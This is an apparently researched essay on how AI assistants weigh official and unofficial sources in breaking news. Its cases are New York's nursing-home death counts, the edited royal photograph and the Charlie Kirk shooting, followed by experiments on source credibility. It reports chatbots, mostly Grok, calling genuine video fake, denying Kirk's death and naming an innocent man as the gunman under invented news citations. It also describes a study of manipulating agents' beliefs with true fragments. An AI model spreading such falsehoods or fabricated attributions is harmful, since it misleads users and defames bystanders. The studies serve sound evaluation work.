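Hours after James published her report in January 2021, the health commissioner, Howard Zucker, released fuller numbers. The Altamont Enterprise's *AG reports more nursing home residents died of COVID-19 than state data* gives his count of 9,786 confirmed deaths among residents up to 19 January, 5,957 in the homes and 3,829 in hospitals. Leaving out the hospital deaths would hide 39% of the total, which is 64% higher than the count for the homes alone. A headline about an undercount "of 50%" could mean either kind of percentage,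 so an assistant should give both counts.

Zucker's count of 9,786 deaths covered confirmed cases only, while the figure of more than 8,700 that the state had published shortly before appears to have included presumed cases as well. Subtracting the older figure from Zucker's therefore probably understates the number of missing deaths, at about 1,000.

In March 2021 the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal reported that Cuomo's aides had rewritten a July 2020 health department report to remove the larger count of residents' deaths. The governor's office replied that the department had not been able to verify the hospital figures adequately. If the newspapers were right, this is the clearest alteration of evidence in the New York case, because the aides must have known the larger count when they removed it. An agency can reasonably hold back a number it has not checked, but it should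 tell readers that the number is missing, because giving only the smaller count misleads them.

According to an August 2020 Associated Press report, Cuomo also argued that it made sense to count only people who died on a nursing home's property. Counting by place of death avoids counting one person twice, once under the home and once under the hospital. But it poorly measures how well the state protected nursing-home residents, because moving a dying resident to a hospital lowers the count.

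WKBW's *Scathing AG report blasts nursing homes' response to Covid-19 pandemic* reported that the state also objected to the word "undercounted". The objection is fair when applied to the state's overall death toll, because James's findings moved deaths from one category to another and did not reveal thousands of people missing from the statewide total. But the word was accurate for the number of nursing home residents who died.

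Zucker also argued that nursing-home residents made up 28% of New York's 34,742 confirmed deaths, below a national figure of 35%. His arithmetic is right, and his count included residents who died in hospitals. Counting only deaths inside the homes would have lowered the share to 17% and made the state look much better. But even the 28% share is weak evidence that New York protected its nursing homes well, because the virus also killed many other New Yorkers in the spring of 2020. Those deaths lower the nursing-home share without reducing the number of residents who died. Deaths per thousand nursing-home residents would be a better comparison.

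The state's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published the audit in March 2022. According to RiverheadLocal (2022), it found that the administration had failed to account for about 4,100 deaths, and it counted 13,919 deaths among residents between March 2020 and May 2021. The auditors also said that the department had not fully cooperated with them. Newsday's *Audit* reports that DiNapoli accused people "at the highest level of state government" of distorting and suppressing the facts, and that the auditors found Cuomo's incorrect figures had made New York look better compared with other states. James and DiNapoli are Democrats, like Cuomo, so hostility between parties does not explain their findings, though rivals within a party can also have motives to discredit each other.

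The audit distinguished between error and intent more clearly than some of the headlines. In a passage quoted by BTPM (2022), it attributes the partial count to poor data at first and "later, a deliberate decision, for certain periods". An assistant should keep that distinction. The department used three separate systems to collect the data, so some of the early confusion was probably honest, but the later figures came from officials who knew what they were leaving out. The audit uses "Executive" to mean Cuomo, his staff and a state task force that included Zucker. It discredits their word on nursing-home deaths and the comparisons they based on the partial count. It does not discredit the statewide death total, or the figure for deaths inside the homes as long as that figure is labeled to show what it leaves out.

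Newspapers cannot withdraw a health statistic as easily as a picture, because it has usually spread into months of articles and charts. But they can attribute it to its source. When ProPublica reported James's findings, it wrote that the health department "says" some 8,400 residents had died, and explained which deaths were missing. An assistant can do the same without a rule change.

### Kensington Palace's family photograph

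On 10 March 2024, Mother's Day in Britain, Kensington Palace released a photograph of Catherine, Princess of Wales, with her three children. She had not appeared in public that year, and the palace had said she was recovering from abdominal surgery. The family picture therefore became evidence about her health, and Northeastern Global News points out that the caption dated it to 2024.

People online soon noticed flaws, including a break in the cuff of Princess Charlotte's left sleeve. News agencies had already sent the picture to their clients. That evening AP, AFP, Getty Images and Reuters "killed" it, telling clients to stop using it, and the British agency PA followed on Monday morning (Tobitt, 2024, *Kate apologises after five news agencies withdraw manipulated family photo*). PA had first asked the palace for an explanation and withdrew the picture when none came (Fortune, 2024).

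The princess then apologised, writing that "like many amateur photographers, I do occasionally experiment with editing". She did not say what she had changed, and the palace did not publish the unedited picture with the apology. In the Levy Armstrong case anyone could compare the two versions, but here outsiders could tell only that someone had edited the photograph, not how much.

The edit discredits the photograph as a record of a single moment, because an edited picture can combine frames taken at different times. The photograph is therefore weak evidence of how the princess looked that spring or when the family posed. The edit does not show that the caption's date was false or that she had not had surgery. A mother tidying up a family portrait has a harmless motive, unlike the White House when it added tears to a prisoner's face. The palace's mistake was giving the edited picture to news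 agencies as an ordinary photograph.

The agencies already had rules against this kind of editing. AP said in a notice quoted by Nieman Lab that the changes to the picture "did not meet AP's photo standards". Such standards generally allow cropping and small corrections to light and colour, but not moving or replacing part of a scene. University of South Wales' *How news organisations decide whether a photo is ‘too edited’* (2024) traces them to the idea that photojournalism must show reality unaltered. The weak point was checking. Reuters said it had withdrawn the picture after a "post-publication review", so it examined the picture closely only after clients had received it.

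AFP then tightened its checks. Its global news director, Phil Chetwynd, told BBC Radio 4 that the palace was "absolutely not" a trusted source any more, according to PetaPixel's *Photo Agencies Compare Royal Family to North Korea After Kate Editing Scandal* (2024). He said that "when you're let down by a source the bar is raised", and that AFP had told all its teams to be more vigilant, even with material from sources they trusted. Losing trusted status meant that AFP would look harder at the palace's pictures, not that it would refuse them all.

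PetaPixel's headline makes more of the North Korean comparison than Chetwynd did. In Mediaite's *Kensington Palace No Longer ‘Trusted Source’ At AFP*, he mentions that AFP's previous withdrawals had involved the North Korean and Iranian news agencies, "just to give you some background". His remark shows how rarely AFP withdraws a picture. An assistant summarising the headline could easily mistake the comparison for a claim that AFP considered the palace as dishonest as North Korea's state media.

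In their January 2026 reports on the Levy Armstrong picture, AFP and AP called it doctored or manipulated and described both versions, but announced no new rule for White House handouts. AFP's 2024 instruction would cover the case anyway, since it applied to all sources, not only the palace.

A kill notice reaches an agency's clients but cannot remove every copy of the picture from the web. An assistant could still find a page from that Sunday afternoon presenting the photograph as genuine, so it should search for a later correction before relying on an official picture.

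### The next statement from each office

Suppose the White House posts another arrest photograph with a caption naming the prisoner and the charge. An assistant can look for the charge in court records, and if it is there, the earlier forgery is no reason to doubt it. The assistant should not describe the prisoner's expression or behaviour from the photograph until it finds another version, such as a news agency's picture or a bystander's video. If it finds none, it should say that the picture comes from the White House and that the same account posted an altered arrest photograph in January 2026. It should not assume that the new picture is fake, because most official arrest photographs are probably genuine and the person in this one may really be crying.

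The same history is almost no reason to doubt the text of an executive order on the White House website. The White House publishes the order to tell people what the president has signed, and agencies and courts would quickly notice a false version. But the White House's claims about what the order will achieve need checking, as any government's would.

When New York's health department publishes a new count of deaths, an assistant should check whose deaths it covers, where they happened and over which dates, and compare those details with the previous count. If the governor uses the count to claim that New York did better than other states, the assistant should look for figures that count deaths the same way in every state. It has much less reason to question a plain statewide total. It also shouldn't assume the department still acts as it did in 2020, since Cuomo and Zucker have both left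 office. The New York State Comptroller's *Use, Collection, and Reporting of Infection Control Data (Follow-Up)* (2023) examined how far the state had carried out the audit's five recommendations, and an assistant should read a follow-up like this before applying the old findings to new figures.

On 22 March 2024, the week after Chetwynd's interview, Kensington Palace released a video in which the princess said that she had cancer and was having chemotherapy. Some people online dismissed it as another fake. The edited portrait justified asking who had filmed the video and whether anyone had altered it, but it was a poor reason to think she had invented the illness. An assistant answering a question about her that evening should have attributed the diagnosis to the princess herself, and mentioned the portrait only if the user asked whether the video was genuine.

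## The Charlie Kirk shooting, when the official account was right

On 10 September 2025 a gunman on a rooftop at Utah Valley University shot and killed Charlie Kirk, a 31-year-old conservative activist and co-founder of Turning Point USA. Officials confirmed his death, and genuine videos of the shooting spread on social media, but some AI assistants were still telling people the next day that he was alive. An assistant could go as wrong here by giving official statements too little weight as it would have by relying on them too heavily in Minneapolis, where officials made false statements.

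### Errors by Grok, Perplexity and Google

Many of the recorded errors were Grok's public replies to users on X. Futurism reported that when someone asked whether Kirk could have survived the wound, Grok replied that he "takes the roast in stride with a laugh". The Star's *False AI 'fact-checks' stir online chaos after Kirk assassination* reported that Grok called the genuine video "a meme edit" with effects added for comedy. Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who analysed several of the videos, found no sign of tampering.

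CBS News found a dozen cases on 11 September in which Grok said Kirk was alive. In other replies, Grok called the FBI's reward offer a "hoax". The offer was real, and Fortune (2025) reported that day that investigators were offering $100,000 for information leading to an arrest. The FBI knows whether it is offering a reward, and anyone can check with the bureau, so an assistant should require strong evidence before calling such an announcement false.

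Perplexity's X account wrote on 11 September that Kirk was "still alive", according to NewsGuard's *After Kirk Assassination, AI ‘Fact Checks’ Spread False Claims* (2025). It also called the shooting a "hypothetical scenario" and suggested that a White House statement on Kirk's death was fabricated. Perplexity told CBS News that the bot lacked improvements made to its other products, and removed it from X.

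Late that evening, Google's AI search summary wrongly identified the last person to ask Kirk a question as the FBI's person of interest. The error was gone by morning. Another Google summary falsely stated that Kirk was on a Ukrainian blacklist, and people spreading that rumour cited the summary as proof.

Grok also accused an innocent man. Before officials had identified a suspect, it named a supposed Utah Democrat as the alleged gunman, "based on verified reports from CNN, NYT, and Fox News". None of them had reported this, and the man was a 77-year-old retired banker living in Toronto. The false attribution made the accusation more persuasive because outlets with different audiences seemed to agree. An assistant could have checked the name against the FBI's appeal, since the FBI probably had not identified the person in its photographs if it was still asking the public who he was.

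NewsGuard and CBS News picked these errors out of a much larger number of replies, so the examples don't show how often the bots were wrong. Neither organization recorded which pages each bot had retrieved, so the bots may have retrieved the official statements and given them little weight, or not retrieved them at all. A likely cause of the errors is that the models were trained on text written while Kirk was alive, and the sudden killing of a famous person resembles many hoaxes. S. Shyam Sundar, a professor at Penn State, told CBS News that such tools rely on how likely an event seems and might draw on posts questioning Kirk's death.

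The error persisted for at least a week in one model. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on 16–18 September in which Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories about the shooting. In 34 cases the model wrongly claimed that Kirk had not been murdered. It may have treated the killing itself as the rumour it was supposed to debunk.

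Human corrections on X usually arrive much later than Grok's answers. *Fact-check? True!* (2026) examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about. Grok typically replied in about a minute, but 84.4% of the posts never received a Community Note, a fact-check that X users write and rate. When X did display a note, it typically appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. Users also wrote 2,981 notes confirming that posts were accurate, but X's scoring code excludes such notes from display. X can therefore display a note correcting a post that calls a genuine video fake, but not a note confirming that the video is genuine.

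### Mistakes by officials

Officials made mistakes too. At 6:21 p.m. Eastern time on the day of the shooting, FBI Director Kash Patel posted that "the subject" was in custody. At 7:59 he posted that the subject had been released, as Lawfare recorded. Police had detained two men, but neither was the shooter, according to Tucker (2025). Patel later told a senator that he could have written "a subject" but did not see the reversal as a mistake (Michigan Public). The wording mattered because "the subject" implies that the police have the killer. An assistant answering at 7 p.m. should have attributed the news to Patel, stated when he posted it, and added that officials had not named a suspect.

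The next morning, the Wall Street Journal reported on an early law enforcement bulletin that described engravings on the ammunition as expressing "transgender and anti-fascist ideology" (CJR, *Liveblogging Through It*, 2025). TheWrap listed the four actual engravings. One began "Hey fascist!" and another quoted an Italian anti-fascist song, but none mentioned transgender people. The Journal added editor's notes. Its report had described the bulletin accurately, so an assistant that repeated the claim needed to attribute it to "an early bulletin".

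On 11 September the Washington County Sheriff's Office in Utah shared what it called a "much clearer image of the suspect". Someone had used Grok to sharpen an FBI photograph, and PolitiFact reported that the result still carried Grok's watermark. Fox 13 noted that the flag on the man's shirt was distorted. Grok had invented the extra detail, as it later did with the masked agent in Minneapolis. The office later edited its post to say the picture appeared to be AI-enhanced.

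Nothing suggests that the sheriff's office meant to deceive anyone. An inaccurate picture of the suspect's face would only have made him harder to find, and the office corrected its post, whereas the White House defended its altered picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong. The mistake does not discredit the office, but it is a reason to check where the office gets the pictures it shares. The repost also made an image from social media look like police evidence. An assistant that found the image should have used the FBI's original photographs instead.

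Utah's governor announced on 12 September that the suspect in custody was Tyler Robinson. Grok then called Robinson a registered Republican in one reply and a nonpartisan voter in others. Voter records show no party affiliation for him. Officials said that "leftist ideology" had influenced him, but Costello and colleagues note that the officials did not present direct evidence for this, so an assistant should attribute the claim to the officials.

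The official account was right about Kirk's death, the video and the reward, but a jury has not yet decided whether Robinson is guilty. He has pleaded not guilty, and a judge ruled on 1 September 2026 that prosecutors had enough evidence for a trial (Putterman (2026), in *Charlie Kirk’s assassination, one year later*). The evidence includes his DNA on the rifle's trigger. A federal laboratory matched a spent casing to the rifle, but its test of a bullet fragment was inconclusive. That result does not show that the bullet came from another gun, although some people took it that way.

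An assistant can also defend an official account too strongly. *@GrokSet* (2026) reproduces an exchange in which Grok correctly told a user that no evidence linked Kirk's widow to the killing. But Grok also put the likelihood of her involvement at "0%" and listed Wikipedia and CNN as "official sources". It said that Robinson "acted alone", which investigators allege but a court has not yet decided.

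### The Stanford audit of same-day news

Suzgun and colleagues tested six chatbots on same-day news, using top stories from six BBC services from 9 to 22 February 2026. Each day, Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 five-option questions for each service, and the chatbots answered them with web search on. The table gives the percentage of the 2,100 questions answered correctly.

| Chatbot | US & Canada | French-language Africa | Arabic | Hindi | Russian | Turkish | Overall |
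|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.6 | 94.9 | 97.7 | 90.0 | 98.0 | 96.3 | 95.6 |
| Grok 4 | 96.9 | 96.0 | 97.7 | 86.0 | 98.0 | 95.7 | 95.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96.0 | 94.3 | 90.9 | 88.0 | 97.4 | 95.7 | 93.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 95.7 | 90.6 | 91.1 | 82.0 | 90.6 | 92.6 | 90.4 |
| GPT-5 | 88.6 | 85.7 | 87.4 | 75.4 | 86.9 | 85.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 74.3 | 72.0 | 70.6 | 54.6 | 68.3 | 74.3 | 69.0 |

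These are high scores for questions about events reported only hours earlier. On an older test with weekly news questions, the best systems' scores rose from about 60% in 2022 to the low 80s by 2024. Gemini 3 Flash's small lead over Grok 4 means little, because Gemini wrote the questions. All six models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

The drop in Hindi was generally larger for the weaker chatbots. Part of the drop comes from the choice of stories, since BBC Hindi runs more local news, which chatbots handle less well in every language. The researchers also sent all their queries from the United States, which may have skewed the search results towards English pages.

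Grok 4 scored 95% on the audit's carefully worded, dated questions, whereas in its replies about Kirk on X five months earlier, Grok was responding to jokes, rumours and video clips. That difference may partly explain the apparent conflict between the score and the replies. Search also matters a great deal. With search switched off, Grok 4's score on the US and Canada questions fell by 46 points, and the chatbots tested this way answered only 51 to 61% correctly, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

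Failed searches and substituted sources together accounted for 71.5% of the wrong answers. In a typical substitution, a chatbot is asked about a country's total imports, finds a page about its crude oil imports, and gives that figure. The chatbot has read the page correctly, so the answer looks well supported. Better search would fix many of these errors, but it might not have helped with Kirk's death, which was already widely reported.

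The multiple-choice format also makes the chatbots look more accurate than they would be in everyday use. On one day in April, the researchers asked the same questions with and without answer options. Accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 70% when the chatbots had to produce the answer themselves.

False premises lowered accuracy far more. The 100 questions with a false detail had a sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer". Grok 4 scored 70%, Gemini 3 Pro 55%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 46% and GPT-5 19%, barely above the 17% expected from guessing. One question asked about the six survivors of an avalanche near Lake Tahoe, although the BBC article had described the nine people who died. The tempting wrong option listed six friends and three guides, which matches the number of deaths.

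GPT-5 accepted the false detail 64% of the time. This weakness matters after a shooting, because people ask questions such as "Why did they stage the Kirk video?" A chatbot that accepts the premise will try to explain something that never happened.

Results were much worse in a test of longer answers. The company Forum AI put more than 3,100 news questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, and found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of the answers about elections (Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026)). The two results are compatible because a multiple-choice answer can be wrong in only one way, while a long answer makes many claims and is counted as wrong if any of them is.

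### Full Fact's tests before and after publication

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested whether its articles improved chatbots' answers. Starting in February 2026, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking. They asked three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT the question just before publishing the fact check, and again afterwards.

In five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. Some entries cover several models, and Full Fact did not report how many answers were correct, so the count does not give an error rate. Many of the mistakes involved pictures. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all treated a fake photograph of a broken aeroplane window as real.

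The published fact checks often helped. Every model that had been wrong about the window corrected its answer, and in other cases Grok and one Gemini model gave the right answer and cited Full Fact. But Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro still described a fake picture of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission as real. Grok withdrew an invented quotation from Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then denied that he was the mayor.

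Gemini 3.1 Pro called genuine footage of a 2020 market fire AI-generated, and repeated the claim after the fact check appeared. In an earlier case, the Metropolitan Police shared a video of a London rally, and Grok wrongly claimed the footage came from a 2020 protest. As with the Kirk video, the official source was right and the chatbot rejected real evidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash made the opposite mistake when it attributed statements to the City of York Council that the council had never published.

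OpenAI and Google objected to the method because Full Fact had used their developer channels instead of the ordinary apps, and had sometimes supplied links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. Google added that the study had used out-of-date Gemini models and that the Gemini website debunked the same claims when the company retested them. But Gemini 3.1 Pro was a recent model, and Google ran its retest after Full Fact had published many of its answers, which made the test easier.

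In a separate project, Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that no model repeated the main falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions, but some gave outdated information as current. A test on a single day can miss an error that users would see the next day.

### Cases the audits leave out

Suzgun and colleagues scored answers against the BBC's reports, so their audit does not test which sources chatbots rely on when the trusted source is in doubt. For example, one Arabic question asked how many Islamic State detainees were moved from Syria to Iraq, a figure the BBC attributed to a spokesperson, Saad Maan. A chatbot that repeated Maan's figure would have been marked correct even if the figure were false.

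The same method applied to Alex Pretti's death could have produced the question "What did Noem say Pretti did with his gun?" The correct answer would be that she said he brandished it. A chatbot could answer that correctly and still wrongly tell the next user that he had drawn the weapon.

Full Fact's tests have a different bias, because fact-checkers mostly investigate doubtful claims. A chatbot that called everything fake would score well on many of the tests, but it would have been wrong about the Kirk video. A chatbot that believed every official statement would have been right about Kirk's death and wrong about Pretti's gun. A useful test would include both kinds of case and give the chatbot only the pages available at the time. Laboratory experiments come closer to this, because researchers can choose which of two conflicting documents is false.

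The experiment by Costello and colleagues has a similar gap. Despite the 34 false denials, talking to the model reduced people's belief in their own conspiracy theories about Kirk by about 7.5 points out of 100, compared with a conversation about cats and dogs. It also raised trust in the official explanation by about five points, though not reliably more than a list of facts did. But the researchers had told the model which side to argue. They acknowledge that some suspected conspiracies may be real, and hope the method would fail against those. After Pretti's death, the same instruction might have led the model to argue with people who rightly doubted the government.

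## Experiments on which sources language models believe

The errors about Good, Pretti and Kirk cannot show how much a source's name affects a model's answer, because the competing accounts also differed in content, wording and reach. Researchers isolate the name's effect by giving a model the same conflicting claims repeatedly and changing only the source named for each. In these experiments, models tend to favour claims attributed to governments and newspapers, as well as any text that appears twice. They also often rely on a source they have just labelled unreliable.

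### The order of preference

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, used invented people, companies and events so that no model could know the right answer from its training. They took tables describing 373 of these entities and changed one detail at a time, such as a birth date or a headquarters, to make 7,440 pairs of equally plausible tables that differed in one detail. They attributed each table to an invented government agency, newspaper, private person or social media account. They tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families.

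Their measure compares a model's answer with and without the source names. Suppose one table puts a festival's budget at $2.0 million and the other at $2.3 million. With no sources named, a model gives the first figure a probability of 55%. The researchers then attribute the first figure to a government agency and the second to a social media account, and the probability rises to 80%. The model's preference for the agency is 25 percentage points:

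preference = P(first answer, sources named) − P(first answer, no sources named) = 80% − 55%

Subtracting the 55% removes any lean the model already had towards the first figure. Models also tend to favour an answer because of its position, so the researchers ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

All 13 models preferred a table with a named source to one without. Eleven preferred both kinds of institution (governments and newspapers) to both kinds of individual (private people and social media accounts). A voting rule that combined the models' rankings placed governments first and newspapers second.

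That order makes sense for a birth date, because the invented agencies included civil registries, which keep such records and have no stake in the answer. DHS had a large stake in whether Alex Pretti brandished his gun. None of the tables had a government describing its own officers' conduct. A model that applied the same preference to Pretti's death would have initially favoured the false account. Schuster and colleagues do not recommend the order either. They consider trust in institutions generally good, but note that lobbyists can capture an institution and that marginalised people are sometimes more credible than the official view.

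All the models also tended to side with the newspaper with the larger circulation or the account with more followers. A large following is a poor guide to accuracy, as the White House's altered arrest photograph showed. Most models slightly preferred local newspapers, people with academic titles, women and older people.

The researchers also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. The answers usually favoured the same source as the models' behaviour, and more strongly, but in 38 of 195 comparisons the preference was significantly reversed. A model's stated view of a source is therefore only a rough guide to how it will use that source.

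### Declining to choose

Forcing a model to pick one of two answers could create a preference that it would not otherwise show. Schuster and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a third option, "Can't be answered". This was the best answer when the sources were not named, because nothing else distinguished the two tables. But seven of the 13 models gave it a probability below 4%, with or without source names. Qwen2.5 32B gave it the highest probability without names, 59%, but only 46% with them. Eleven models still ranked the four kinds of source in the same order as before.

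Newer models that write full answers also tend to leave out disagreements between sources. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 questions along with web pages that disagreed about the answer. They split each response into single claims and counted those that some pages supported and others contradicted. A sentence reporting both views would not count as a conflict, because each page supports part of it. About half of all claims counted as conflicts (51% for GPT-5.4-Mini, 53% for GPT-5.4-Nano and 54% for Qwen3-32B). Prompts asking for balance changed these figures by less than two percentage points, and one made Qwen3-32B slightly worse.

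Many of these questions were matters of opinion, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design, so the results may not carry over to a shooting. But the results suggest that telling a model to be balanced will not reliably make it write a sentence like "police say he fired first, and a bystander disputes it". Telling it to name the source of each disputed claim might work better, though the study did not test this.

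### Repetition

Schuster and colleagues next set one government table against social media accounts in three ways. When two different accounts each supplied an identical table, every model switched to the social media answer, with an average shift in preference of 34 percentage points. When the researchers named both accounts above a single table, the models still preferred the government's answer, and the shift was only 6 points. When they showed one account's table twice, the shift was 30 points, and every model again preferred the repeated answer.

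The models gave weight to the duplicated text and almost none to the second witness, when they should have done the opposite. Repeating a table also made the models more likely to believe it when it had no source.

The experiment repeated the weaker source, but after a real shooting, news outlets usually copy the police statement. If repetition has the same effect in that case, forty reprints of "the man fired first" would strengthen the model's existing preference for the official account.

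Telling models that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice" weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original order. Training worked better. The researchers took Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, and kept a frozen copy of it. They then trained the model to respond to a repeated table as the frozen copy had responded when nothing was repeated. The training minimised this quantity:

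loss = 0.2 × D(frozen copy, trained model; no repetition) + 0.8 × D(frozen copy without repetition, trained model with repetition)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The first term preserves the model's ordinary preferences, and the second removes the effect of the copy. With a prompt to consider credibility added, the shift caused by repeating an unattributed table that was set against a government one fell from 45.9 points to 9.55, a cut of 79.2%. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government table. The researchers had used only newspapers and private people as sources in training, so the improvement carried over to kinds of source the model had not seen.

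The method preserves the model's original preferences, so a model that trusted governments too much would still do so. The repeated tables were also identical, so a program could have deleted the duplicates. But news sites reword wire stories and add a line or two, and nobody has shown that the trained model would treat those as copies.

### Using a source after calling it unreliable

*The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, August 2025), short for Synthetic Media Literacy Test, measured whether models act on what they know about sources. GPT-4o wrote documents about fictional agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of seven sources, from Encyclopaedia Britannica and the New York Times down to the anonymous forum 4chan, fan fiction and unsigned conspiratorial rants. The researchers warned every model to disregard untrustworthy documents. The table gives the lowest and highest error rates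 across the sources.

| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "I don't know" when only a dubious source has the answer | 99–100% | 37–71% | 99–100% |
| Choose the better of two conflicting sources | 10–34% | 3–29% | 1–28% |
| Write a summary without using the worse source | 20–79% | 5–67% | 41–87% |

OpenAI's o3 usually chose well between two sources, but when it had only a dubious source, it almost always repeated that source's claims. This weakness matters most in the first hour after an event, when there may be only one account.

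While planning one summary, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that a piece of fan fiction was "not a factual source" and should be used with caution. Its finished summary still included a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that appeared only in the fan fiction.

Some of the errors in the middle row were reasonable answers. Ahdritz and Kleiman counted a response as wrong if it gave both figures or said "I don't know". In a version built on real news articles, Gemini 2.5 Pro was marked wrong 24% of the time, but it declined to answer 22% of the time, so nearly all of its errors apparently came from caution. In one case, Reuters and an unknown site disagreed about the colour of Colin Powell's shirt. Gemini called Reuters more trustworthy but did not commit to an answer.

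All the models in the SMeL Test are now old, but studies from 2026 found similar gaps in newer ones. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, up to GPT-5, on questions with numerical answers, such as what share of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973. After answering, each model was told that a named news outlet gave a different figure, and was asked again. The study used 132 real outlets with published reliability ratings. In matched comparisons, the more reliable outlet changed the model's answer more in only 51 to 52% of cases, when chance would give 50%. An outlet's popularity had about twice as much influence as its reliability, though both effects were tiny. Larger and newer models were better at resisting false figures, but no better at telling reliable outlets from unreliable ones.

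Models do not know the outlets well, which is part of the problem. When asked to rate reliability first, they gave ratings that correlated with the published ones at 0.41, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They also only partly used their own ratings, which correlated at 0.46 with how far they changed their answers. Asking for a rating raised the correlation between answer changes and the published ratings from about 0.03 to 0.09. An assistant could also rank pages by reliability before the model reads them.

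These results fit with the strong preferences that Schuster and colleagues found. "Government agency" and an account name ending in four digits are clearly different kinds of source, but two news outlets may have equally respectable names. A model can therefore be quite consistent in which kinds of source it prefers, yet barely distinguish good sources from bad ones of the same kind. The questions also differed, since the models often already had an answer of their own in the later study but never did in the earlier one.

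Technical language can also make models trust a source more than they should. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number. In some versions, one source backed its figure with impossible statistics. For example, an analyst who had studied 2,400 customers reported a retention rate of 75% with a margin of error of 0.03 percentage points, when the true margin for that sample size is about 1.7 points. The models identified the flaw 95 to 100% of the time when asked to review this claim on its own. In the workplace chat, however, impossible statistics still increased a source's influence about 74% as much as valid ones did.

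Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning in one chat shows how this happened. The analyst claimed 49%, while the other sources averaged about 82%. The model called the analyst's margin "suspicious" but still gave the analysis significant weight, and settled on 52 to 55%. Some failures were different. In the marketing questions, the models rarely spotted an impossible figure even when they saw it alone.

Pradhan and Goley's conclusion that warnings only make models sceptical of everything holds for some models but is too strong for others. On a scale where 1 means adopting the source's figure completely, an instruction to verify the statistics lowered Claude Opus 4.5's reliance on the source by 0.24 when the numbers were impossible and by 0.05 when they were valid. The instruction lowered Sonnet 4.5's reliance by about the same amount in both cases.

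Models may give the same undeserved credit to an official report with exact times, speeds and distances. Since models check a document better when they see it alone, an assistant could examine each important document separately and pass the result to the step that writes the answer. The study did not test this, and Sonnet 4.5's reasoning suggests that a warning in the notes might not be enough.

### Rumours assembled from true posts

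A model that judged every source correctly could still draw false conclusions from them. Hu, He and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 1,090 rumours from six news events, including the 2014 siege of a Sydney café, in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*. The models read posts made of true fragments, none of which established the rumour. Twelve of the 14 accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time. In the Sydney case, a model saw reports of hostages and a count of 13, and concluded that there were 13 hostages, although no post linked the count to the hostages.

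Acceptance stayed above 50% both when five runs of a model voted and when another model reviewed their reports. The five runs had all read the same posts, so their agreement was not independent confirmation.

The researchers built a program that checks whether any single post supports the claim without an added assumption, and warns the model if none does. Across four models, the warning raised the accuracy of their decisions by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points. The check suits simple claims, such as a number or a name, but it could wrongly flag a conclusion that follows from two posts together. For example, if one post reports that the dead man's gun never fired and another that only he and the officers were armed, then the officers fired every shot, but neither post alone supports that conclusion.

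The acceptance rates come from material designed to mislead, so they do not measure how often models make mistakes on an ordinary feed. But genuine evidence from officials can invite the same kind of inference, as the photograph of Pretti's pistol at Noem's news conference did.

### Speakers with a motive

In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models take into account a speaker's motives for distorting the truth. In one experiment, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated quantities of coloured dots and then saw another player's number. They moved their estimates further towards that number when they had secretly observed the player's real answer than when the player had offered it as advice. By the same logic, an email that a police department never meant to publish should carry more weight than its press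 release.

The researchers then compared ten models with a formula for how a rational listener should treat advice. It assumes that a speaker chooses words to maximise a mixture of two rewards:

joint reward = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's reward

The number λ measures the speaker's benevolence, from 0 for someone purely selfish to 1 for someone who cares only about the listener. A rational listener considers why the speaker gave the advice. Praise from a stranger on a $1,000 commission is weaker evidence that a product is good than praise from a close friend who earns nothing, because the stranger would have praised the product even if it were bad.

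In short scenarios about finance, property and medicine, GPT-4o's judgements correlated at 0.91 with the formula's when the formula used the model's own ratings of each speaker's trustworthiness and incentives. The other leading models that answered without extended reasoning scored between 0.79 and 0.88. Reasoning models did worse, ranging from 0.72 for o3-mini to 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1.

The skill mostly disappeared with real material. When three models read transcripts of 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, every correlation was below 0.2. Longer transcripts generally gave worse results. Adding a sentence that told the model to consider the channel's "intentions and incentives" raised the correlations, but to at most 0.31. The test measures whether a model acts consistently with its own view of the speaker, so a low score does not mean the model was wrong about the product.

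These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. None of the speakers was a public authority. But a news page about a police shooting is more like the YouTube transcripts than the short scenarios. The department has an interest in defending its officers, but the page may not state this, and its many other details could distract the model. An assistant could therefore note whose conduct each source is describing before weighing the accounts.

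### Stated records and past failures

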